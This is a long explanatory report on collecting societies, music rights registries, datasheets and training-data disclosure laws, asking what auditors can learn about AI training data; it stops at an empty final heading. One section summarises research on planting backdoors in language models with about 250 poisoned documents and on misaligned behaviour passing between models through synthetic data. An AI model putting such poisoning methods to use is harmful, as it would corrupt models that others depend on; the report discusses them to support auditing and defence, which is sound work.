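# Collective licensing bodies, rights registries and fingerprinting as sources of training data provenance

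## What collecting societies do and what a dataset record contains

A collecting society is an organisation that licenses copyright for many owners at once, collects fees from users of the works, and divides the money among the owners. Lawyers also call it a collective management organisation, or CMO. These societies began in theatre and music, and now also license books, journals, film and visual art. To license works and divide the fees, they must track who owns each work in each country, and which radio station, streaming service or university used it.

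Developers of AI models use copyrighted works too. They train a model by running very large collections of text, images or sound through it and adjusting it until it captures their patterns. Outsiders, including auditors and safety researchers, can rarely find out which items those collections held. One suggestion is to adopt the collecting societies' system of payment and reporting. A developer that has to pay for the works it uses would also have to report them, and the report could serve as a training record, an item-by-item list of what went into the model.

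### Why owners license together

Managing copyright in person is harder for a songwriter than for a novelist, because any orchestra in any town can play a song, while one contract with one publisher covers most of what happens to a book. *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), Mihály Ficsor's handbook for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), traces the fully developed collecting society to a dispute over this problem in Paris. In 1847 two composers, Paul Henrion and Victor Parizot, and a writer, Ernest Bourget, sued the Ambassadeurs, a restaurant on the Champs-Élysées that put on regular concerts, and won. The orchestra had been playing their songs without payment, so they had refused to pay for their seats and meals until the restaurant paid them.

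The ruling left them with a right they could hardly use, because cafés in Marseille, Lyon and Lille were probably also playing their songs, and three men could not visit them all. A collective body followed in 1850, and the Société des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs de musique (SACEM) soon replaced it. SACEM could monitor performances across the country, license the venues, collect the fees and pay them out after deducting its costs. Playwrights had organised in 1777. Their society negotiated general terms with theatres, monitored performances, and collected and distributed the fees, but it left each author to license individual plays. Sound recording, broadcasting and the photocopier later meant that other owners' works were also used in more places than they could monitor themselves. By 2022 CISAC, the international confederation that 18 societies founded in 1926, had 232 members in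 120 countries.

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, give the economic reason for collective licensing: for a small use, negotiating can cost far more than the licence is worth, so either nobody uses the work or people use it without paying. They argue for collective AI licences, which the paper's publisher, the Copyright Clearance Center, sells. But they accept that owners of large and valuable catalogues often do better by dealing directly with AI companies, as the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axel Springer and News Corp did with OpenAI. Such deals bypass the collecting societies, so the societies' usage reports would not show them.

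A society's licence can be voluntary, extended or statutory. Under voluntary licensing, owners authorise the society to act for them. Their works form its repertoire, and it can sell a blanket licence, a single permission that covers the whole repertoire for a stated use. An extended collective licence starts from the same agreement, but the law also applies it to owners in the same field who never joined. European Union law allows this only where the society is sufficiently representative, and, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains, owners may withdraw their works at any time. Under a statutory (or compulsory) licence, the law grants the permission on set terms, and an owner normally cannot refuse.

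Some societies also collect levies, which are charges set by a general rule and owed regardless of which works people copy. Several countries put a levy on blank discs and phone storage to compensate for private copying. Charging this levy does not require identifying the works copied, so whether a list of works exists depends partly on the legal scheme.

### One song through the licensing chain

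A recorded song involves two separate legal properties, the work and the recording. The work is the composition with its lyrics, and the recording is one performance of it, captured in a file or on a disc. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*, songwriters commonly assign the work to a publisher, while the label usually handles licensing for the recording. If a second band covers the song, there are two recordings but still one work. The identifier for a work is an ISWC, and the identifier for a recording is an ISRC.

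When an American FM station plays the song, it pays for the work through a performing rights organisation but owes nothing for the recording. A non-interactive web radio service using the statutory licence must also pay for the recording. A society called SoundExchange collects that money and distributes 50 per cent to the recording's owner, 45 per cent to the featured artist, 2.5 per cent to the other musicians and 2.5 per cent to the other singers. Because the FM station needs no licence for the recording, the label has no licensee to report the play. Licensing produces a record only where somebody has to pay, and courts and legislatures have not settled whether AI training requires payment.

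The rest of the chain is easiest to follow in Europe, because *Directive 2014/26/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) sets out the steps in law for societies that license online music across several countries.

The songwriters or their publishers first register the song with their society, stating which rights they hold and the countries where the society may act for them. If the two writers belong to different societies, each society represents only its own member's share. Each society must be able to name the owner of every right and share it represents in each country.

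A streaming service then takes a licence for the repertoire. If the service makes a justified request, the society must tell it which works, rights and countries the repertoire covers. Once listeners start playing the song, the service must "accurately report the actual use" of it. It does this in a usage report, which lists what the licensee used, how often and when.

The society must then match each recording that was played to the registered work it contains. An ISRC alone is not enough to identify the work, because applicants for one supply the track title and the featured artist's name but not the songwriter's. A society's match rate is the share of reported use, usually measured in money, that it links to a registered work.

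The society now invoices the service, naming the works, the rights and the uses as far as the service's report allows. It passes the money to the owners with a statement of the period, the countries, the deductions and the amount from each service. If both societies bill for the same rights in the song, the service can challenge the invoices. Owners, other societies and services can demand corrections to the underlying data when they have reasonable evidence of an error.

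Those disputes improve the records, because an owner whose payment is missing looks for the mistake, and so does a service billed twice for the same song. Few people have a similar reason to check a training dataset's documentation.

The pressure applies only to entries that affect money, though. Another article of the European Union's directive requires licensees in general to give a society the information "at their disposal" that it needs to collect and distribute fees. The article does not entitle the society to ask how a licensee obtained or cleaned a file, although a contract could go further, and a licensee cannot supply a fact it never logged. The directive allows online services, rights owners and other societies to request repertoire data, but it does not list auditors or researchers, and it lets the society control how the data is reused.

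### What a dataset record holds

A record of training data instead documents provenance, meaning where an item came from, how the developer obtained it and what the developer did to it before training. An auditor would want to see the source, the date and means of collection (such as a publisher's delivery or a web crawl), the permission the developer relied on, the filtering, and the version of the dataset used for training.

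The training stage matters too. Developers of language models usually start with pre-training on a vast, mixed collection that gives the model its general abilities, then fine-tune it on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen collection that shapes how it behaves. A thousand documents that would be a tiny fraction of the pre-training collection may make up most of a fine-tuning set.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) summarises the documentation of Stable Audio 3, a family of music and sound generators. Its developers report that they trained the medium and large models on licensed material from the AudioSparx catalogue and on Creative Commons recordings from the sound-sharing site Freesound. They used AudioSparx alone for the final training stages of the small music model. They ran a program that flagged Freesound recordings likely to contain music, had an outside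 content-detection company check those, and removed whatever the company identified as copyrighted.

That short description covers source, permission, filtering and stage, which is more than most developers of music models provide. It does not show whether a particular recording was in the set. The tutorial also cautions against treating the procedure as proof that the corpus is free of copyright.

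The standard template for documentation of this sort is the datasheet, an idea that Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. They drew up questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Dataset creators have to explain, among much else:

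- how they acquired the data, over what period, and whether that period matches the one in which people created the material;
- whether the people whom the data describes received notice and gave consent, and whether they can revoke it;
- what cleaning or removal took place, and whether the raw data survives;
- which licences or third-party restrictions apply;
- whether there will be corrections and updates, and what happens to older versions.

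Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising their datasheet questions with researchers, lawyers and product teams at two large American technology companies. The product teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these were grouped in one section, so the group moved each question to the stage of work it concerned. On the advice of outside lawyers, the group replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts. They also warned that a datasheet can expose its creator to legal risk. That risk would be considerably greater for a record that determines what a developer owes.

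*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still starts from the datasheet format and finds that the datasheet needs only a few more questions to cover security.

A datasheet is not a training record. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not for tracking provenance or versions, and that they do not prove what a dataset contains. They also wanted people to fill in datasheets by hand, because the effort makes creators reflect on what they are doing. That suits a collection of face photographs, one of their worked examples, but nobody could do it item by item for a crawl of billions of web pages.

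### The proposal and its three questions

Licensing records and datasheets have roughly opposite strengths. The comparison below uses the European rules for online music as its example of a usage report.

| | Datasheet | Usage report to a collecting society |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of description | The dataset as a whole | The individual work |
| Source and means of collection | Yes | Not required |
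| Permission | Licences and restrictions on the dataset | The society's licence |
| Filtering and versions | Yes, in general terms | Not required |
| Who can contest it | No set procedure | The society, owners and the licensee can contest data or invoices |

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) proposes combining collective licensing with records of individual works. Kochetkov coded 40 laws, court rulings and policy documents from 2019 to 2026, chiefly from the European Union and the United States, and found that they generally do not require developers to provide evidence about individual works. Under the proposal, developers would log each work as they take it in, with the date and the legal basis for using it, because only they can create this record. A qualified outside party would audit the log and report to a regulator, while the public would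 see only aggregate information. Collecting societies would license works whose owners had not reserved their rights and distribute the money.

Kochetkov's design responds to gaps in existing rules, but Kochetkov reports no trial of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) reports that the European Parliament called for related measures in a resolution adopted on 10 March 2026, which urged the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licensing and to propose full transparency duties for AI providers. Gervais and Finlay write that collecting societies may have to adapt their databases to track and allocate uses by language models.

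Training also fits the licensing chain awkwardly. A streaming service can count each stream, but a developer might copy a book once, discard a third of it as duplicate text and train on the rest several times, and somebody has to decide which of these acts is the "use" to report. A log made at intake, as Kochetkov suggests, would record what the developer acquired, but an auditor couldn't tell from it what the model learned from, because it would include works that the developer later filtered out.

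If the fee depends on the works used, the developer saves money by leaving works out of its report. A flat fee removes that incentive, but the developer then has little reason to itemise the works unless the licence requires it. The proposal therefore depends on how the fee is set and on someone having the power to check the report, as well as on the developer paying.

Even a complete and accurate report would answer only some of the questions people ask about training data. Who owns an item, whether a developer trained a given model on it, and whether it matters for safety are separate questions, but discussions of data transparency often conflate them. A laboratory paper on a dangerous pathogen might have a well-documented publisher and a serious bearing on misuse without anyone knowing whether a given model was trained on it. A hit song might have a complete record of ownership and licensed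 use but no relevance to safety research.

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* similarly distinguishes between kinds of evidence. In its tables of music systems' training data, 43 of 105 entries list the source only as undisclosed, in-house or from the web. The tutorial does not treat that label as a finding of unlawful use, or a "licensed" label as an audit of every right involved. Permission and use in training need separate evidence. Safety also needs its own evidence, because no one has to judge what a work contains at any point between registration and payment.

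## What auditors need to know about training data and what developers disclose

Auditors and safety researchers want to know whether a dataset contains material that could make a model dangerous or make tests of the model misleading. A short description from the developer is enough to answer some of their questions, but others require a search through every item.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish several levels of disclosure, which come down to four:

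- **Description.** The developer publishes facts about the data but none of the data itself. These can concern the dataset (its size, sources and filtering) or its supply chain (who collected it, from whom, and under what licence or consent).
- **Membership query.** Someone submits an item, such as a book or a web page, and the holder of the dataset answers yes or no.
- **Partial access.** The developer hands over some of the data, such as samples from each stage of training, or the instructions it used to generate the data.
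- **Full access.** The developer opens the entire dataset for at least one stage of training or testing.

An exact text search misses paraphrases and translations, so the answer to a membership query (whether a particular work is in the training data) depends on how close a match the developer decides to count.

### Six questions about a dataset

Developers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. If the questions leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match a popular benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. A membership query is a good way to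 check for such leaks, because the auditor already has the test questions. A developer's description of its filtering would only assure the auditor that the questions had been removed.

Hazardous technical material, such as detailed virology papers, may be legal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the pre-training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it, though they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. An auditor could search a developer's training data for known papers to see whether the filter had removed them. The auditor would need a random sample of the data to estimate how much other hazardous text remained.

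Neither method works for documents that an attacker has planted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, in this case a trigger phrase that made the model produce gibberish. The number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data. An auditor doesn't know what the planted text looks like, so has nothing to submit as a query. A random sample of one document in a thousand would have about a 22 per cent chance of including any of the 250, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Finding planted documents takes full access to the training data, preferably with a record of each document's source.

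Finding illegal images also requires searching the whole dataset. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion links to captioned images that developers had used to train image generators. It found 3,226 entries that pointed to suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. Because most researchers may not lawfully hold such images, the developer or an authorised body has to compare the dataset with codes computed from known abuse images.

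Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and an auditor may not be able to detect problems in that text by reading it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model that preferred owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour was passed on in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious data, but the effect depended on the two models sharing the same starting model. An auditor could therefore miss the problem even with access to the whole dataset. A description of the supply chain can be more useful here than the data, because knowing which model generated the numbers would at least tell the auditor which model to examine.

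The access needed to check a dataset for personal data depends on who is asking. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1 per cent of CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images, and found credit cards, passports, driving licences and job applications. That small sample was enough to show that the problem was widespread. But a person who wants to know whether a dataset includes their own name or photograph needs a membership query, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one.

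### Three gaps between disclosure and accountability

That mismatch is an example of what Shen and colleagues call the specification gap, the distance between the stated aim of a transparency law and the disclosures that would achieve it. Legislators often want to help people protect their copyright or privacy, yet the laws they pass require only descriptions of the data. A copyright owner who reads that a dataset "contains copyrighted material" still doesn't know whether it contains their book. Even the right disclosure doesn't always resolve the concern behind the law. For example, disclosing how well a dataset represents different groups doesn't establish whether the model is fair. A developer can compensate for unrepresentative data by giving more weight to under-represented groups during training, and a model trained on representative data can still be biased.

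The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Advocates of AI transparency often compare it to nutrition labels, and Shen and colleagues use the comparison to show how badly labelling can fail. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

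Descriptions of training data are hard to check. An outsider with access only to the finished model cannot tell whether the people in the data consented, or how much the developer paid its annotators. Even an outsider who receives a list of items must still check whether the developer trained on everything listed and whether it left anything out. Researchers have some methods for the first check. The second is much harder, because they must already suspect that a particular item is missing before they can test for it.

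Shen and colleagues describe an impact gap between accurate disclosure and any change in what developers do. Consumers may not understand the disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to. Developers may also comply unhelpfully, for example by listing thousands of sources in no useful order. After the United States required food producers to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Shen and colleagues favour writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit organisations, who can interpret them for everyone else. Auditors belong to that expert audience, so the impact gap probably hinders them less than the other two gaps do.

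### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train each model. Providers must use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The requirement has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

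The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form. Its main fields are as follows.

| Part of the form | What the provider has to enter |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | Provider, model versions, any model it was built on, and date of release in the EU; types of data (text, image, audio, video), each with a broad size range and the kinds of content; latest collection date; languages |
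| 2.1 Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, meaning one that exceeds 3 per cent of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| 2.2.1 Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of data |
| 2.2.2 Other private datasets | Whether there are any, and the types of data; names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 Crawled data | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; collection period; kinds of website; the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
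| 2.4 User data | Whether the provider trained on users' conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on other models' outputs; names of those models if they are on the market, otherwise a description |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned itself |
| 3. Processing | Measures to respect owners' reservations of rights and to remove illegal content |

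Small and medium-sized companies may list fewer domains: the top 5 per cent or 1,000, whichever is lower.

The size ranges are very wide. For text, the middle option runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), so one dataset in this range could be ten thousand times as large as another. Providers do not have to reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. They must cover every stage of training, but the form does not separate pre-training from fine-tuning, so a reader cannot tell at which of these stages a provider used a source.

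The form gives the least space to licensed data, which includes data licensed from collecting societies. A developer that licensed a society's entire repertoire of songs would only have to tick "yes" and "audio". The European Commission justifies this by saying that the rights holders are parties to the licensing agreements. That is convincing for a newspaper that signed its own contract with an AI company, but much less so for a songwriter whose society signed for thousands of members at once, or for a non-member covered by an extended collective licence. The public may therefore learn least about the data for which the licensing industry has the best ownership records.

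The list of domains comes closest to identifying individual items. For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped content from a particular site and used it in training. Such requests would amount to membership queries for whole websites, but providers do not have to answer them.

Few of the fields address the auditor's six questions. The field on synthetic data is the most useful, because it can identify the model that wrote the text. Providers need to describe their measures for removing illegal images only in general terms. No field covers leaked test questions, planted documents or the filtering of hazardous but legal research. The AI Act limited what the Commission could require, since the summary is meant to be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and the Commission is meant to take account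 of trade secrets.

### California's AB 2013

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). They must state, among other things, where the data came from, how they cleaned it, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether they used synthetic data.

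Like the European form, the California law requires only a description, but it sets no standard format, so developers can post the information on their websites in whatever form they like. The law names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's Attorney General to do so under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private claimant would have to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose. An author could not meet this requirement just by showing that a developer had trained on a book, and would have a stronger reason to sue under copyright law.

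A developer that answers frankly takes the same legal risk as one that publishes a frank datasheet. OpenAI's disclosure lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. As Orr points out, copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their works are included. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. A federal court in California rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

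Orr doubts that more detailed lists would bring accountability, because they would not explain why a developer chose its data. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, for instance, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages. This objection is serious for anybody studying whose writing the data over-represents. It matters less to an auditor looking for a leaked benchmark or an illegal image, who needs to find the item regardless of why it was included.

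### How well providers have filled in the form

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the European summaries. It divides the form into 242 questions and scores each answer 1 if sufficient, 0.5 if partial and 0 if insufficient. It then weights the questions by importance and combines the scores into two grades. The transparency grade covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness grade covers whether readers can find and understand it. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, now publishes the results.

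The grades have limits. In the initial assessment, one researcher scored each document and another verified the scores, so the two did not grade independently. The researchers also used their own judgement to set the weights, which run from 1 to 25. Most importantly, the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* assumes that the facts in a summary are correct unless the document contradicts itself, so a provider can get a high grade for a well-completed form whose answers are consistent but false.

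In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December the AI Accountability Lab had counted 80 summaries in its *GPAI Training Transparency* and graded 64 of them. It also listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it could find none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. That list is preliminary, and some of the models may not legally need their own summary. For example, OpenAI's published summary for GPT-5.6 Luna could be enough for Sol if Sol is a minor modification of Luna.

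The selection below compares some of the leading laboratories with Pleias, a French developer, and Apertus, a public Swiss project.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
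| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI earned a C or C+ for transparency, and none scored above a C for usefulness. Apertus and Pleias show that a provider can complete the form properly, but a commercial laboratory facing copyright suits has more to lose by naming its sources.

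The provider of an image model trained only on licensed data can get good grades without naming any photograph or photographer. Bria 3.2, whose provider says it was trained only on such data, received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues note that the form requires relatively little disclosure about licensed data.

The weaker summaries tend to omit the same details. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without identifying the version they used. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot at regular intervals. If an auditor knew the version, they could look up which pages the developer might have trained on, though not which ones remained after the developer's filtering.

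At that point no provider had said which specific websites it crawled, despite the field for the most important domains. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so website owners cannot easily block them. The AI Accountability Lab also objected to wording such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether Microsoft used the measure for that model. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Several summaries were hard to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

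Scores for overall openness had already been falling before most of these summaries appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average score for major developers dropped from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with computing power and the use and impact of models after release. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, which added questions about data acquisition and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

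### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the summary requirement. It can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if the dialogues fail. The office has limited staff for this technical work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

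The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the European authorities had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and not answering that one can lead to a fine.

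In early December, the AI Accountability Lab described the office's investigation of the summaries as still under way and mentioned fines only as a risk. Enforcement has coincided with more disclosure. In early August, the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December, it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

The AI Office can press providers to fill in the missing fields, such as the crawled domains. It will not check whether a provider trained on a particular work, because the AI Act rules out a work-by-work assessment.

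## Registers of works and of rights reservations

Checking whether a provider trained on a particular work first requires an unambiguous way to identify the work. The music industry has registers that give each song a code and list who claims a share of it. Several organisations have also built or planned registers where owners can refuse permission for AI training.

### Codes for songs, recordings and people

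A songwriter owns the copyright in a song as soon as they create it, without having to register it. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The industry's registers therefore hold claims that owners have submitted, and the contracts behind those claims usually stay private.

Senftleben, in *Copyright Data Improvement for AI Licensing*, lists the main codes that the music industry uses to exchange this information.

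| Code | What it identifies | Who assigns it |
|---|---|---|
| ISWC | A work | Collecting societies, under a system run by their confederation, CISAC |
| ISRC | A recording | Usually the label, using a prefix from a national agency |
| IPI | A writer or publisher with an interest in works | Collecting societies |
| ISNI | A contributor's public name, in any creative field | Registration agencies |

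Societies record each work's ownership in their own databases, as a list of shares, and none of these codes contains that information. To register a song, a writer or publisher submits its title, its writers and the shares they claim.

The list of shares can get long, because copyright law puts few limits on how owners divide a song. Cooke (2014) explains in *Trends* that a writer can transfer all or part of a copyright, for its full term or for a few years, in one country or worldwide, and can later renegotiate the deal. Publishers often appoint one society to license copying and another to license performance. An accurate entry therefore has to specify the right, the country and the period as well as the owner and the share.

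### When the shares don't add up

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write a song and agree to split it 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Ana has one publisher for the whole world. Ben has one for Europe and another for North America, and Chloe has none. Their song gets a single ISWC. Ana's band then records it in a studio and again at a concert, and a singer on another label records a cover. The three recordings have three ISRCs and two owners, but the writers' shares are the same for all of them.

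Ben's European publisher, working from an early draft of the agreement, registers 40 per cent instead of 30. The claims for Europe now total 110 per cent, which shows that somebody has claimed too much, but not who. Societies usually hold back at least the disputed money and ask the claimants for their agreements. If the writers never agreed on a split and cannot settle the matter, a judge may have to decide how much each contributed.

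Other mistakes are harder to spot. If Chloe never registers, the claims total 80 per cent and a fifth of the song has no known owner. If Ben's publisher claims 40 per cent and someone enters Chloe's share as 10, the total is still 100, so the error doesn't show. Every society involved may also miss a conflict, because each database can hold a plausible set of shares that contradicts the set in another country. A streaming service might notice only when the societies' invoices add up to more than it owes for the song.

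### Three attempts at a world register

A single register for the whole world would bring such conflicts to light. The industry has tried to build one several times.

The American society ASCAP, the Dutch society Buma/Stemra and a British alliance of two societies formed the International Music Joint Venture (IMJV) in 2000. They wanted one central database with one standard for entering data. Hits Daily Double's *NEW EUROPEAN ONLINE RIGHTS FIRM WANTED* reported that they ordered the database from the technology company Atos Origin for €8.1 million, with delivery due in April 2002.

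ASCAP's competitor BMI had already joined four European societies in a rival project called Fast Track. BMI's *Five Major Copyright Organizations Confirm Global* (2000) announced that July that members would keep their own databases and give one another access to them. Fast Track survived the failure of the IMJV. PRS for Music's *Global Repertoire Database makes strong progress with plans for 2013 well underway* reports that it had grown to 12 societies and that its technology ran networks serving more than 100 organisations.

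WIPO launched its International Music Registry in 2011. Milosic (2015), in *The Failure Of The Global Repertoire Database*, writes that enthusiasm for it faded, and Senftleben records no concrete results. A simpler WIPO service, WIPO PROOF, opened in 2020 and closed in February 2022. It issued dated fingerprints to prove that a file existed at a given time.

The most ambitious attempt was the Global Repertoire Database (GRD). It grew out of meetings that Neelie Kroes, then the European commissioner for competition, held with the industry from September 2008. According to WIPO's *Global Repertoire Database* (2011), a working group chose the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2010 to manage the project and ICE, a joint venture of the British society PRS for Music and the Swedish society STIM, to supply the technology.

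The planned Global Repertoire Database (GRD) would let a publisher register a song once instead of separately with societies around the world. If claims conflicted, the GRD would send the query back to the societies that had supplied the data, an ASCAP representative explained in MusicRow's *Global Repertoire Database at MIDEM This Year It Is Real* (2013). The database would cover works but not recordings, so somebody would still have had to link each recording's ISRC to the right song.

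The first release was due in 2015. In July 2014 PRS for Music confirmed that the project could not go ahead. Music Week estimated that about £8 million had been spent and thought it unlikely ever to be repaid.

### Why the Global Repertoire Database failed

The best-documented cause is a dispute over money. Publishers, Google and Apple's iTunes had seats in the working group, but thirteen collecting societies provided the funding. Milosic reports Deloitte's estimates that the database would cost €23–32 million to set up, with the societies paying in proportion to their size, and €6.4–11.6 million a year to run. About €10 million (£8 million) had already been spent, so most of the cost was probably still to come. At least six of the thirteen societies then withdrew their future funding. Music Ally named ASCAP, PRS for Music, Canada's SOCAN, France's SACEM, Italy's SIAE and Spain's SGAE.

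The database looked worthwhile for the industry as a whole. Deloitte expected it to save between 0.7 and 1 per cent of global royalty revenue each year. Even at 0.7 per cent, the savings would have covered the highest estimate of running costs once royalties passed about €1.7 billion, and societies were already collecting several times that. But publishers and streaming services would have shared the benefit without sharing the set-up costs. In *Who will build the music industry’s Global Rights Database?*, Edwards, a board director of a British association of music managers, blames this mismatch for the project's failure.

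Another explanation is that the societies feared the database would make them unnecessary. If a streaming service could look up every owner and share, publishers could license it directly and calculate the payments without a society. Cooke (2014) reported this theory at the time in *PRS confirms Global Repertoire Database “cannot” move forward*. The societies did have an interest in preventing this, and the projects that survived, such as Fast Track, left them in control of their own data. But they had also funded the GRD for years while its purpose was widely known. The theory is based on what the societies stood to lose, and there is little direct evidence that this fear drove their decision.

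The publishers' international confederation wanted to continue with a smaller "GRD Lite". This would make sense if only the societies felt threatened, but also if the publishers hadn't been the ones paying, so their reaction doesn't settle the matter.

Rival projects help to explain the timing. Societies had traditionally licensed music only in their own countries. As they began to offer licences covering several countries, they formed joint ventures with their own databases. PRS for Music and STIM already owned ICE, and Germany's GEMA later joined them. By 2014, a society could leave the GRD and still expect to have a usable database.

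Milosic also mentions incompatible data standards and the complexity of Europe's many national societies. These problems must have made the work slower and more expensive, and Cooke reports missed deadlines. The problems seem less likely to have been decisive, since Fast Track connected societies that had the same ones. Fast Track's task was easier, though, because linking databases doesn't require anyone to decide which of two conflicting entries is correct.

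The societies most likely fell out over costs that others would not share, when they had alternatives they controlled. In the United States, a 2018 law created the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a licensing body with its own national database, and Senftleben attributes its success partly to that law.

Rights data elsewhere remains scattered. ASCAP and BMI now combine their ownership data in a service called Songview, but gaps are likely to persist because so many other societies exist, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review. A 2020 feasibility study that Senftleben cites estimated that data problems made at least 15 per cent of Slovak, Estonian, Hungarian and Dutch works difficult to exploit. In May 2026 the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) published a survey of databases across the creative industries. It found duplicate records, inconsistent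 entries and uneven use of the standard codes, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* (2026). The office plans to use a project called CopyrightView to connect the existing databases while leaving each with its current holder, a design closer to Fast Track's than to the GRD's.

An auditor with a list of songs therefore has no single place to look up their owners. Even a finished GRD would have shown only who owned each song, because it was not designed to record who had used a song, whether to train a model or for any other purpose.

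### Registers of refusals

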